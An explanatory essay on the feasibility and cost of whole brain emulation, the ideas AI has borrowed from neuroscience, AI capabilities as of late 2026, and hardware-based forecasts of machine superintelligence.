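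Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. Engineered viruses deliver genes for a set of small protein tags, and each neuron makes a random selection of the tags. Dyed antibodies then reveal which tags each piece of neuron contains. If two fragments on either side of a damaged slice have the same combination of tags, they probably belong to the same cell.

Eighteen tags give 2^18, or 262,144, possible combinations. A mouse has about 270 times that many neurons, so many would share a barcode, but this matters little if neurons with the same barcode are rarely close together. Payne expects to reach millions or billions of combinations. In early 2025, Balwit wrote that nobody yet knew how much labour barcodes would save.

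Barcodes are also awkward for copying a particular person. Neurons have to be alive to make the tags, so doctors would have to deliver the viruses throughout the person's brain before death, and the method wouldn't work on a brain that had already been preserved.

Google's tracing software, PATHFINDER, works without barcodes by dividing the images into fragments, considering possible ways to join them, and scoring how closely each result resembles a real neuron in shape. Google trained it on thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. Schons says PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold and gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that is the speed of one person checking the software's work, checking a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years.

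A newer result from Google suggests almost the same total. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes reduced its errors by 4.4 percent, and estimates that this would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain. If the work falls in proportion to the errors, the total before the improvement was about 3,600 person-years.

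That is 28 times less than Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, a large improvement but well short of 80-fold. Wellcome's lower cost estimate implies about $70,000 per person-year, so the remaining proofreading would cost around $250 million, more than E11 Bio's entire budget. The $100 million target therefore depends on barcodes working very well or tracing software becoming several times better. Neither seems unlikely, but nobody has shown either at the scale of a whole brain. The largest funded test is an American project that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

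For a human brain, the same calculation gives more than 8 million person-years. A team of 1,000 people could finish in a decade only if software reduced the work by almost another thousandfold. Assuming proofreading becomes essentially automatic, Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one. He multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000, but a factor of 2,400 would probably be better because imaging costs depend mainly on volume.

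### Giving each neuron its properties

Even a perfect connectome would lack most of the parameters a simulation needs. Schons estimates that a fairly simple model neuron, together with its synapses, has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable parameters. Simulating a human brain would therefore require between 9 trillion and 900 trillion.

Expanded tissue can supply more molecular labels than electron microscope images can. Payne reports that E11 Bio can distinguish more than 20 kinds of signal in one sample, although some of these are the barcode tags. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels per neuron. Nobody therefore knows whether the missing factor is close to one or more than ten.

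Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying small animals to learn how the brain's structure relates to its function. Researchers would record an animal's neurons, disturb some of them to see what happens, then map the same animal's wiring and molecules. With enough examples, a program might learn to predict how a neuron behaves from what it looks like and which proteins it contains. Researchers could then apply the program to larger brains that they can't fully record.

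This is a sensible plan, but datasets like these are still rare and expensive. The zebrafish recordings used in ZAPBench come from a project that has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Human neurons also differ from those of fish and mice, so a program trained on animal data would need to be checked against living human tissue, such as the small pieces surgeons remove when treating epilepsy. An Allen Institute article from May 2026 says that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might have to infer the function of "some neurons". For a human brain, they would have to infer the function of nearly all neurons.

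### Recording a living brain

Nobody has recorded every spike from at least 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues report coverage of at most about 80 percent of the brain, in larval zebrafish, and those recordings are usually too slow to separate one spike from the next. In mice, microscopes can follow about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain.

Larger brains are harder to record from because light can't reach most of their neurons and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Electrodes can detect individual spikes, but from a few thousand neurons at most.

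Progress has still been fast. In the 1980s researchers could record about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings per second. They can now record a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings per second. Schons describes the improvement as 1,000-fold, but his figures imply 20,000-fold, so capacity has doubled about every three years. At that rate, it would take more than 50 years to record every human neuron 200 times a second, and the physical obstacles make it doubtful the trend will last that long.

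Connectomics has a large advantage because preserved tissue doesn't change while researchers work on it. They can take years over the imaging and add microscopes whenever they can afford them. But imaging at this resolution destroys the brain, so they have to make all their recordings first. If the finished model behaves oddly, they can't test how the original would have responded.

A human emulation would be hard to validate. In small animals, researchers can check a model against recordings and interventions. Human recordings come from patients and cover only tiny parts of the brain, so researchers would mostly have to judge the emulation by what it said and did. That might be enough to show it was intelligent, but if it wasn't intelligent, they would have few clues about which of its trillions of parameters were wrong.

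### Finding out how the brain learns

Learning rules are the hardest part to infer from a single scan, which can't even show whether a synapse's strength has been stable for years or doubled the day before.

Molecular labels could show which receptors and enzymes are present, but researchers would still need experiments to find out how those molecules affect a synapse over minutes, days and months.

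The most direct way to study how synapses change is to keep neurons alive in a dish or a slice of tissue, stimulate them in a controlled way, and measure the effect on their synapses. Researchers discovered the effect of spike timing on plasticity through experiments like this. Characterising the rules for a whole brain would take far more of them. For example, testing 1,000 kinds of connection at 10 spike timings in 5 chemical conditions, with 20 repeats, would require a million experiments. The total would grow if the result also depended on the synapse's history. Neurons in a dish may also learn differently from neurons in a brain.

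Researchers can also use microscopes to image the same synapses in a living mouse repeatedly over several weeks. This shows natural learning as it happens, but only in a small sample of synapses near the surface of the brain, and at lower resolution than a scan of dead tissue.

If connectomes become cheap, researchers could compare the brains of animals that have learned something with those of animals that haven't. Schons projects that a fly connectome could cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars once proofreading is automatic. At $300,000 each, mapping 50 trained flies and 50 untrained ones would cost $30 million. Worm connectomes from five stages of development already show how wiring changes with age. Since each connectome comes from a different animal, such comparisons show typical changes rather than the history of any one synapse.

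Researchers could also simulate the molecules inside a synapse and derive the rule from their chemistry. The simulation would provide a complete history of every molecule it included, which no experiment can do. But it would be wrong if it left out an important molecule or used the wrong reaction rates, so researchers would still have to test its predictions on real synapses.

Once somebody has worked out the rules for one person, much of that work might apply to other people, because their synapses use broadly the same molecules. But genetic differences can affect how people learn, so an emulation that used average rules might gradually become less like the person it was copied from. Average rules should be fine for general intelligence as long as they are stable.

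### What could advanced AI speed up?

AI already does much of the tracing and seems likely to do most of the proofreading. It could also help to compress images, choose informative experiments, fit models to data and run the microscopes. These are large gains, but they don't make gels swell faster or shorten the wait in an experiment that tests what an animal remembers after a month.

Schons doubts that faster software will speed up the whole project by the same factor, because the project has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. If AI made 80 percent of the work 100 times faster but couldn't speed up the other 20 percent, the whole project would go just under five times faster.

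According to an informal estimate from 2026, emulating a human brain would still take about six months after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) if nearly everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. The author says that the ideas are their own but that they wrote the text with an AI model. They also say that the model produced most of the appendices, which contain most of the calculations, so it would be unwise to rely on the detailed figures.

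To copy a human brain, researchers would first have to learn how neurons change, then test a complete mouse emulation before risking a human brain, which they could scan only once. These steps would have to happen largely in order, however intelligent the AI helping the researchers is.

A year looks optimistic. At the rate Wellcome assumed, scanning a human brain within a year would require building 240,000 electron microscopes. The estimate instead assumes much faster light microscopes with high enough resolution to trace every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have so far demonstrated the speed and the resolution only separately. Checking that an emulated mouse learns properly would also take months, and overlooking one molecule could mean repeating the scan.

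Advanced AI might discover that an emulation needs much less detail than researchers now expect. It might also be possible to scan parts of several brains and fill in the rest using general rules, at least for an emulation that isn't meant to reproduce a particular person. Several years after AGI seems a more reasonable guess for when emulation will arrive than one year after, unless AI can also expand manufacturing extremely quickly.

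### What does "unattainable" mean?

Some people who call brain emulation unattainable really mean that other kinds of AI will reach machine intelligence first. They may well be right, but that doesn't imply that a careful enough copy of a brain would fail to work.

The claim that emulation is impossible in principle has much less support. No known law of physics prevents researchers from imaging a preserved human brain at the resolution needed to see its synapses. They may never be able to record every neuron in a living brain, but that would rule out emulation only if they also couldn't work out what the neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Preservation might also destroy something essential to memory or learning. And if the brain has no scale separation, meaning no level below which the finer details can be ignored or summarized, no practical amount of detail would be enough.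 Experiments on small animals could reduce these serious uncertainties.

Emulating a human brain is impossible with present budgets and methods. The New York Times (2025) reported that mapping even a mouse brain would take decades or centuries with the methods then in use, and Januszewski and Rieger wrote in April 2026 that whole mammalian brains remained "far out of reach". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. A $1 billion human connectome would require a price of about one cent per neuron. Proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which is 100,000 times as much. The total cost per neuron has fallen about 165-fold since the first worm connectome in 1986, from $16,500 to around $100 for small animals.

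## How much has AI design needed to know about the brain?

The cost of copying a brain would hardly matter to someone who only wants general intelligence if another design could supply it. People who expect another design to work often mention aeroplanes. Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, points out that nobody had to scan a bird to build an aeroplane. He adds that submarines look little like fish and that a water filter isn't a scanned kidney, and he expects intelligent machines to resemble brains about as loosely.

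### What the aeroplane analogy proves

Different mechanisms can perform the same function. A bird gets both lift and thrust by flapping its wings, while an aeroplane gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from an engine. So even if everything that has thought so far has had a brain, it doesn't follow that a thinking machine must work like one. Schons, who wants brain emulation to succeed, uses the same comparison to explain why language models aren't emulations.

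The analogy with flight doesn't show that general intelligence has a second mechanism, or that people will find it before they learn to copy the brain. Flight was a comparatively easy case. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests that workable designs are fairly common, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) starts from the premise that very few of the many possible designs would work, and so recommends studying the one that does. Engineers could also test a wing in a wind tunnel and see at once whether its lift had improved, but nobody has such a simple measure of intelligence.

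Tyler's examples also work best for narrow functions. A kidney balances the body's salts and releases hormones, and a water filter does neither. An aeroplane can't land on a twig or feed itself as a bird can, but passengers only need it to take them somewhere. General intelligence is by definition broad, so a machine that excelled at only one part of it, as a chess program does, wouldn't qualify.

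Tyler also argues on economic grounds that the organisations best placed to build intelligent machines, such as search companies and hedge funds, want superhuman abilities rather than a human-sized mind that needs a body. This is a good reason to expect most of the money to go to designs other than brain emulation, though it isn't evidence of whether those designs will succeed.

Even aircraft design owed something to birds. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that watching buzzards had led him to believe they regain their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers' aircraft balanced in a similar way. Tyler accepts that the brain may provide useful clues and objects only to copying it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how detailed the clues need to be.

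### What AI took from neuroscience

Zador, Fellous and colleagues claim in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that all the major leaps in AI originated in neuroscience. AI has certainly borrowed a lot from the field.

The oldest is the artificial neuron, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. It adds up its inputs *xᵢ*, each multiplied by a weight *wᵢ*, and fires if the total reaches a threshold θ:

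output = 1 if Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ ≥ θ, otherwise 0

A unit with two inputs, both weighted 1, and a threshold of 2 fires only when both inputs are active. If the threshold is lowered to 1, it fires when at least one is active. Networks of such units can therefore compute logical functions. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described a way for a network to learn its weights from its mistakes.

The design of convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, came from recordings of single cells. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere within a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers of these two kinds, and Yann LeCun later trained similar networks to recognise handwriting. Convolutional networks have far fewer weights to learn because they apply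 the same small filter across the whole image. Connecting every point of a 100 × 100 image to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 100 million weights, whereas a 3 × 3 filter takes nine.

Temporal-difference learning came from animal behaviour. Suppose a dog learns that a bell means food, and later that a light comes before the bell. The dog starts to respond to the light, even if the light has never come before food. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a rule that explains this. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward to expect in each situation, and corrects it whenever the next moment is better or worse than expected:

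δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),  V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Here *r* is any reward received, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the speed of learning. If γ is 1, the bell already has a value of 1 and the light has none, the step from light to bell gives δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the light's value rises although no food has arrived. Programs using such methods later played backgammon and Go at expert level. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that certain dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like δ, so an algorithm that psychology had inspired some years earlier helped to explain the brain.

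The table adds two smaller borrowings that Hassabis and colleagues describe.

| AI method | What its designers kept | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | Weighted inputs and a threshold | Timing of spikes, dendrites, chemistry |
| Convolutional network | Small local filters, tolerance to position, a series of layers | Most feedback connections and cell types |
| Temporal-difference learning | Learning from errors in predicted reward | The circuits that compute the error |
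| Experience replay, which retrains a network on stored past events | The idea that the hippocampus replays recent experience | How hippocampal cells store it |
| Dropout, which ignores a random selection of units during training | Unreliable firing | Its causes and actual statistics |

In every row, a sentence or a short formula is enough to state what the designers kept. Some borrowings were already theories rather than findings. Stanford HAI, a research institute, gives the example of the Hopfield network, a simplified model of memory that inspired an early learning network called the Boltzmann machine. None of the borrowings needed a connectome or recordings from thousands of cells. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that the guidance AI gets from neuroscience often rests on decades-old findings. They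 consider this a missed opportunity, and they may be right, but it also means AI has advanced a long way using a coarse and dated picture of the brain.

### What it did not take

The method that trains nearly all modern networks, backpropagation, comes from calculus. Take a chain with one hidden unit, where h = w₁x and the output is y = w₂h. If the target is *t* and the error is E = ½(y − t)², then the effect of each weight on the error is:

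∂E/∂w₂ = (y − t)h,  ∂E/∂w₁ = (y − t)w₂x

To correct *w₁*, the algorithm needs *w₂*, the strength of a connection further along. A computer can read that value from memory, but a synapse has no obvious way to get information about the strength of other synapses downstream. This is one of the main reasons the algorithm is called biologically unrealistic. Some neuroscientists think brains approximate it by other means, but nobody has established that they do.

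According to Hassabis and colleagues, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what backpropagation meant for understanding intelligence. They thought that minds emerge from many simple units working in parallel. So an interest in brains helped the method catch on, although its inventors didn't derive it from the brain.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a disputed case. When it processes a word, it computes how relevant each available word is and mixes in information from each accordingly:

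aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),  outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

The vector *qᵢ* represents the kind of information relevant to word *i*, *kⱼ* the kind that word *j* can provide, and *vⱼ* the information that word *j* passes on. The designer sets the lengths of all three vectors, and *d* is the length of *qᵢ* and *kⱼ*. In "the dog chased the ball until it burst", a trained network might give "ball" a large weight when processing "it".

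Transformer networks use a mechanism called attention. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it draws on a principle of the cortex, that a brain must direct its limited resources to the inputs that matter. In 2023 Zador and colleagues said only that attention in the brain had "loosely inspired" such networks, which seems closer to the truth. Visual attention in primates moves from one region of a scene to another, so the brain avoids processing everything at once. Some earlier image networks did copy this by taking a series of glimpses. A standard transformer compares all the words in a text with one another, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. It passes on information selectively, but it does not reduce the computation needed to find what is relevant. Engineers have a practical reason to choose this design, because it suits chips that can do enormous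 numbers of multiplications in parallel.

Developers then train transformers mainly on human writing. This weakens the comparison with aeroplanes, which were not made to fly by training them on records of birds in flight.

### Bostrom on backpropagation

In the 1998 version of his paper, Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically with size. He thought Hebbian learning might do better. By 2012 researchers had used backpropagation to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network with about 650,000 neurons, and in 2020 OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights.

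The judgement was reasonable when he made it. Each layer multiplies the error signal on its way back, and the smooth threshold functions then in common use contributed a factor of at most 0.25 to that multiplier. After 20 layers, this factor alone could shrink the signal to 0.25²⁰, or about a trillionth, of its original size. Researchers later found several remedies, including different functions, better starting weights and connections that let the signal skip layers.

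Bostrom was also right that the amount of computing required rises steeply. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each word or piece of a word in its training text, so making both the network and the text 1,000 times larger takes a million times as much computing. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion of these pieces, which took around 3 × 10²³ operations. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997, by Bostrom's figures, would have needed about 6,700 years to perform them.

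Backpropagation calculates how every weight should change in a single correction, using about three times the computation needed to run the network once, whatever its size. Testing the effect of changing each weight separately would require running GPT-3 175 billion times. Hebb's rule also takes little computation, but by itself it doesn't use any information about whether the output was right.

His other objection was that backpropagation needs a signed error for every output unit, and he couldn't see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few specialised tasks. Text turned out to provide this feedback. GPT-3 has an output for each of about 50,000 possible next pieces of text. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.2 and the next word is "dog", the error for that output is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the error for every other output is the probability the model gave it. Each word of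 ordinary writing therefore supplies about 50,000 signed errors without anyone having to label it.

Bostrom preferred machines that learn over machines that people fill with facts, and that broad preference has held up well. But he expected builders to need learning rules closer to the brain's than the ones they have used.

### A guide rather than a blueprint

Demis Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist and co-founded the AI company DeepMind, so his view of how much AI should borrow from the brain has had unusual influence. In 2012 he and the roboticist Rodney Brooks contributed opposing short essays to a collection for Alan Turing's centenary. Hassabis complained that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain as a source of algorithms. He wanted them to study the representations and processes it uses, such as how it forms concepts from what it perceives. Brooks thought that researchers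 had reached a dead end by modelling brains on computers and computers on brains.

By 2017 Hassabis and colleagues had made the position more exact, using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. For adding numbers, the goal is to get the sum, the algorithm might be to work through the columns and carry digits, and the implementation might be gears or transistors. They wanted to learn about the brain's goals and algorithms and cared much less about its implementation. They called biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement" and contrasted their approach with the Blue Brain Project's detailed copying of circuits.

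They also proposed using the brain to check existing algorithms. If neuroscientists find that the brain uses a method that performs poorly in machines, engineers have a reason to persevere with it. Findings about dopamine neurons gave some support of this kind to temporal-difference learning. Rejecting an algorithm because the brain doesn't seem to use it is less safe. Anyone who had rejected backpropagation for that reason would have dropped the most productive algorithm in the field.

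In a July 2017 review, Hassabis and colleagues expected ideas from neuroscience to become "increasingly indispensable" for closing the gap with human intelligence. Google researchers had presented the transformer a month earlier. Most of the later progress in language models came from making transformers larger, training them on more data and then training them further by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has roots in animal psychology, but little of the rest required new discoveries about the brain.

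In the 2012 collection to which Brooks and Hassabis also contributed, the biologist Dennis Bray advised people who wanted more intelligent machines to stick to copper and silicon, and thought that reproducing a human brain would take other materials. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua, another contributor, observed that signals travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly in brains than in processors, while computers have far more memory. Because of these differences, an algorithm that suits one may be a poor choice for the other.

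### What AI could do by late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as intended), and does not mention brain data. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

A more revealing test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, and when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. The score for each level depends on how many actions a model needs compared with the second-best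 of ten people:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that needs twice as many actions as that person therefore gets 25 percent for a level it has completed.

By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent. In September, Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With a harness that preserved more of the model's earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9 percent and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

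Opus 5's score may partly reflect training on similar puzzles, because the format was public by then. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. The same concern applies to Astra, which came later still. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize's organisers say a near-perfect score isn't proof of general intelligence, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the world.

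The abilities are also uneven. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra the highest overall score, 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164.

Newer evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, points to a bigger gap. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and then finds the longest ones that models can complete. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the main findings. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where success depends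 on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work to argue that the tasks models can manage in that work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. He attributes the gap to the need for tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, since real work is rarely so clear-cut.

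These systems already do a wide range of difficult intellectual work without copying the brain in detail. Whether they have general intelligence is much less clear, because judgement on open-ended problems is a large part of what people mean by the term.

### What brains still do better

Brains learn language from far less data than language models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 73 million by the age of ten. GPT-3 trained on roughly 3,000 times as many, and later models on far more. The comparison is a little unfair, since the child also sees and touches things and starts with a brain that evolution has prepared. The gap also narrows after training. Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people needed. Still, nobody knows how to give a machine a broad education from as few words as a child hears.

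Brains also keep learning. Most AI systems stop changing when training ends, so an image classifier trained at one hospital may do worse at another with different scanners and can't correct itself, as Zador and colleagues observed in 2026. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task overwrites what it knew about an old one. A method called elastic weight consolidation borrows its solution from synapses, some of which become harder to change after learning. When a network that has learned task A moves on to task B, it minimises:

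L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2)Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

*L_B* is the error on the new task, θ\*ᵢ is the value that weight *i* had after task A, and *Fᵢ* measures how much task A depends on that weight. The penalty pulls the important weights back toward their old values. It helps on modest problems but hasn't given machines an animal's ability to learn throughout its life.

Developers have mostly worked around this by letting models write notes and reread them. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 to 98.6 percent when the harness preserved its reasoning as well as its notes. Memory outside the weights may be enough for a game, but it is doubtful whether notes could replace what a doctor learns from 20 years of seeing patients.

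The brain's energy use is even harder to match. According to Zador and colleagues, training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. That would run a 20-watt brain for about 5,700 years. The brain uses so little energy partly because neurons rarely spike. But a company trains a model once and can then run many copies, so the comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage. High energy use makes AI expensive and limits who can build it, but it doesn't limit what AI can think about.

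### Bodies and the embodied Turing test

Physical skill is AI's most obvious weakness. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI "passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table", and that no existing system could make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. A system in the real world has to act continuously, with incomplete information, and cannot start again after a mistake.

In 2023 Zador and colleagues proposed the embodied Turing test. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the real species. For example, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would begin with simple animals such as worms and work up to primates. No AI was close to passing in 2023.

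They argued that matching an animal's senses and movements is most of the work of building general AI, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller. Evolution did proceed in that order. Since they wrote, however, AI has become very good at research-level mathematics while household robots remain clumsy, so AI doesn't have to develop in the same order. The test measures only behaviour. A machine could pass it with a controller that works nothing like a nervous system, as the virtual fly's trained walking controllers illustrate, so even passing it completely wouldn't show that builders need to copy brains.

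In a separate document, also called *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Bing Brunton argues that a body may be necessary for intelligence, since everything we agree is intelligent has one. This is weak evidence by itself. Before the Wright brothers, every heavier-than-air thing that flew under its own power, apart from a few models, had flapping wings, yet flapping proved unnecessary for flight. Brunton's point about how much a body helps is stronger, because springy limbs and well-placed sensors do work that a controller would otherwise have to do.

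LeCun, a co-author of the 2023 proposal, has long argued that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn how the world behaves, largely from video and from their own actions. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture turns what the machine sees now, *x*, and what it sees next, *y*, into compact descriptions with an encoder *E*. A predictor *P* then tries to guess the later description from the earlier one and the action *a*:

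loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The machine doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. Designers must keep the encoder from giving everything the same description, because prediction would then be perfect but useless. Zador and colleagues think the approach fits the way infants learn, first by watching and then by acting. But these networks also learn by backpropagation. Even if LeCun is right about language models, his remedy is another engineered design that draws on a general idea from psychology.

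### Do trained networks resemble brains?

Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue in *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) that understanding how the brain processes information requires building models that can perform cognitive tasks. AI research had just produced some of these models, so neuroscientists began to compare them with brains.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues recorded from neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys looking at pictures. They showed the same pictures to many artificial networks and tried to predict each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better. The best accounted for about half of the variation that any model could have predicted. The researchers used the recordings to choose the weights in the sum, but the network's features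 came only from its training on objects. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues reported even closer matches between transformers and recordings of brain activity in people reading sentences. For some recordings, the best models accounted for nearly all the predictable variation.

Critics doubt that such scores reveal a shared mechanism. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that a network can predict neurons' responses using features that differ from the brain's but happen to occur alongside them. In ordinary photographs, anything with an elephant's shape also has an elephant's skin, so a network that relies on texture could predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. The difference would show only in an altered picture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In tests like that, people usually identify the animal by its shape, while many networks have identified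 it by its texture.

The language results have a more technical problem. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds earlier, so if researchers randomly split moments between training and testing, a model can score well by using that resemblance. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a trivial model using only this resemblance did better than language models on some of the same data. High scores may therefore have little to do with language.

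Even a real resemblance wouldn't strengthen the case for copying brains. If a network trained only to recognise objects develops features like those in the visual cortex, then the task and the images were enough to produce them, and its builders didn't need to copy them from monkey brains. The evidence from vision is a little less clear, because convolutional networks were built with some of the cortex's layout.

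### Does deep learning support functional modelling?

In its loosest sense, functional modelling means building something that does a job the brain does, regardless of how the brain does it. Deep learning strongly confirms that this can work, because machines now recognise objects, translate and prove theorems using parts that correspond to no particular cells. But a pocket calculator is also a functional model of the brain in this sense, and the idea hardly depends on neuroscience.

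Borrowing principles from the brain has arguably been a partial success. Modern AI follows the outline of Bostrom's plan, but its learning rule isn't the one he expected to find in the brain, and its starting networks look nothing like a newborn's. The principles still in use, such as weighted connections and learning from errors, are general enough that engineers might have reached them without studying the brain, though there is no way to test this.

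In at least one case, more training data made up for leaving out structure borrowed from the brain. In 2020 Google researchers applied a transformer to images, with very little built-in structure for relating neighbouring pixels. Trained on moderate amounts of data, it did worse than convolutional networks, whose local filters were modelled on the visual cortex. With around 300 million training images, it matched or beat them.

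Deep learning provides no evidence that the brain's modules can be replaced one by one with efficient code. No leading AI system contains a component that could replace a particular 1,000 neurons in a brain. The success of these systems shows only that people can get a long way toward machine intelligence without attempting such replacements.

Zador and colleagues could fairly reply that until recently researchers could borrow only coarse ideas from the brain, and that connectomes and large recordings may reveal finer principles that would help with continual learning or physical skill. Engineers could test this by building two robots with the same body, computing power and practice time, and basing one controller on a mapped circuit and the other on a conventional network. If the first robot learned to clear a table in a tenth of the time, this would show that detailed knowledge of the brain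 is useful to AI design, even though neither robot contained a copy of a brain.

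## How does the assumed route change the expected date of superintelligence?

Many forecasts of machine intelligence start from an estimate of when computers will be fast enough. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows tenfold in about five years. Kurzweil's higher estimate for the brain is 10^19 operations per second, and Moravec's estimate is 10^14. Someone who thinks a machine will need the first figure should therefore expect the hardware about 25 years later than someone who accepts the second, even if they agree on how fast computers improve.

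If the best computer today performs *C₀* operations per second, the task requires *C*, and computing power doubles every *D* years, then:

years to wait = D × log₂(C / C₀)

The table applies this formula to the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second.

| Operations per second | What they might be enough for | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if power doubles every 18 months |
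|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Matching the brain's function (Moravec) | 2004 | 2007 |
| 10^17 | Simulating every synapse (Bostrom) | 2014 | 2022 |
| 10^19 | Simulating every synapse (Kurzweil) | 2021 | 2032 |
| 10^22 | Multicompartment neurons | 2031 | 2047 |
| 10^25 | Cell chemistry | 2041 | 2062 |

With the slower doubling time, the date in the bottom row is 55 years later than the date in the top row. A mistake about the doubling time shifts the top date by three years and the bottom date by 21.

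### Dates based on hardware

Bostrom used this method in 1998. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to machines that fast. For the software, he made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would take about 15 years, until 2012, to discover enough of the brain's basic principles to use them in a computer.

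The hardware forecast came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second in 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. Between the 1997 machine and El Capitan in 2024, the top speed doubled about every 16 months, within the range Bostrom assumed. He had been willing to rely on Moore's law, the historical trend behind these doublings, only until about 2012.

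The neuroscience forecast didn't come true. Researchers still don't know the brain's learning rules or its starting layout well enough to copy them. AI advanced quickly after 2012 without that knowledge.

Bostrom also thought that slow hardware explained AI's disappointing record up to the 1990s. He quotes Moravec, who noted that researchers' budgets had shrunk about as fast as computing became cheaper. Researchers used $10 million machines in the 1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, so for decades their programs stayed at about a million instructions per second, roughly the power of an insect's brain. Slow hardware may well explain that record, but computing power can't have been the only thing missing, because the fastest computer passed Moravec's figure for the human brain in 2005 and nothing like human-level intelligence followed.

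In his paper's abstract, Bostrom said he would outline a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, and some readers took this as a prediction. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he hadn't meant to rule out a case against it, and he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

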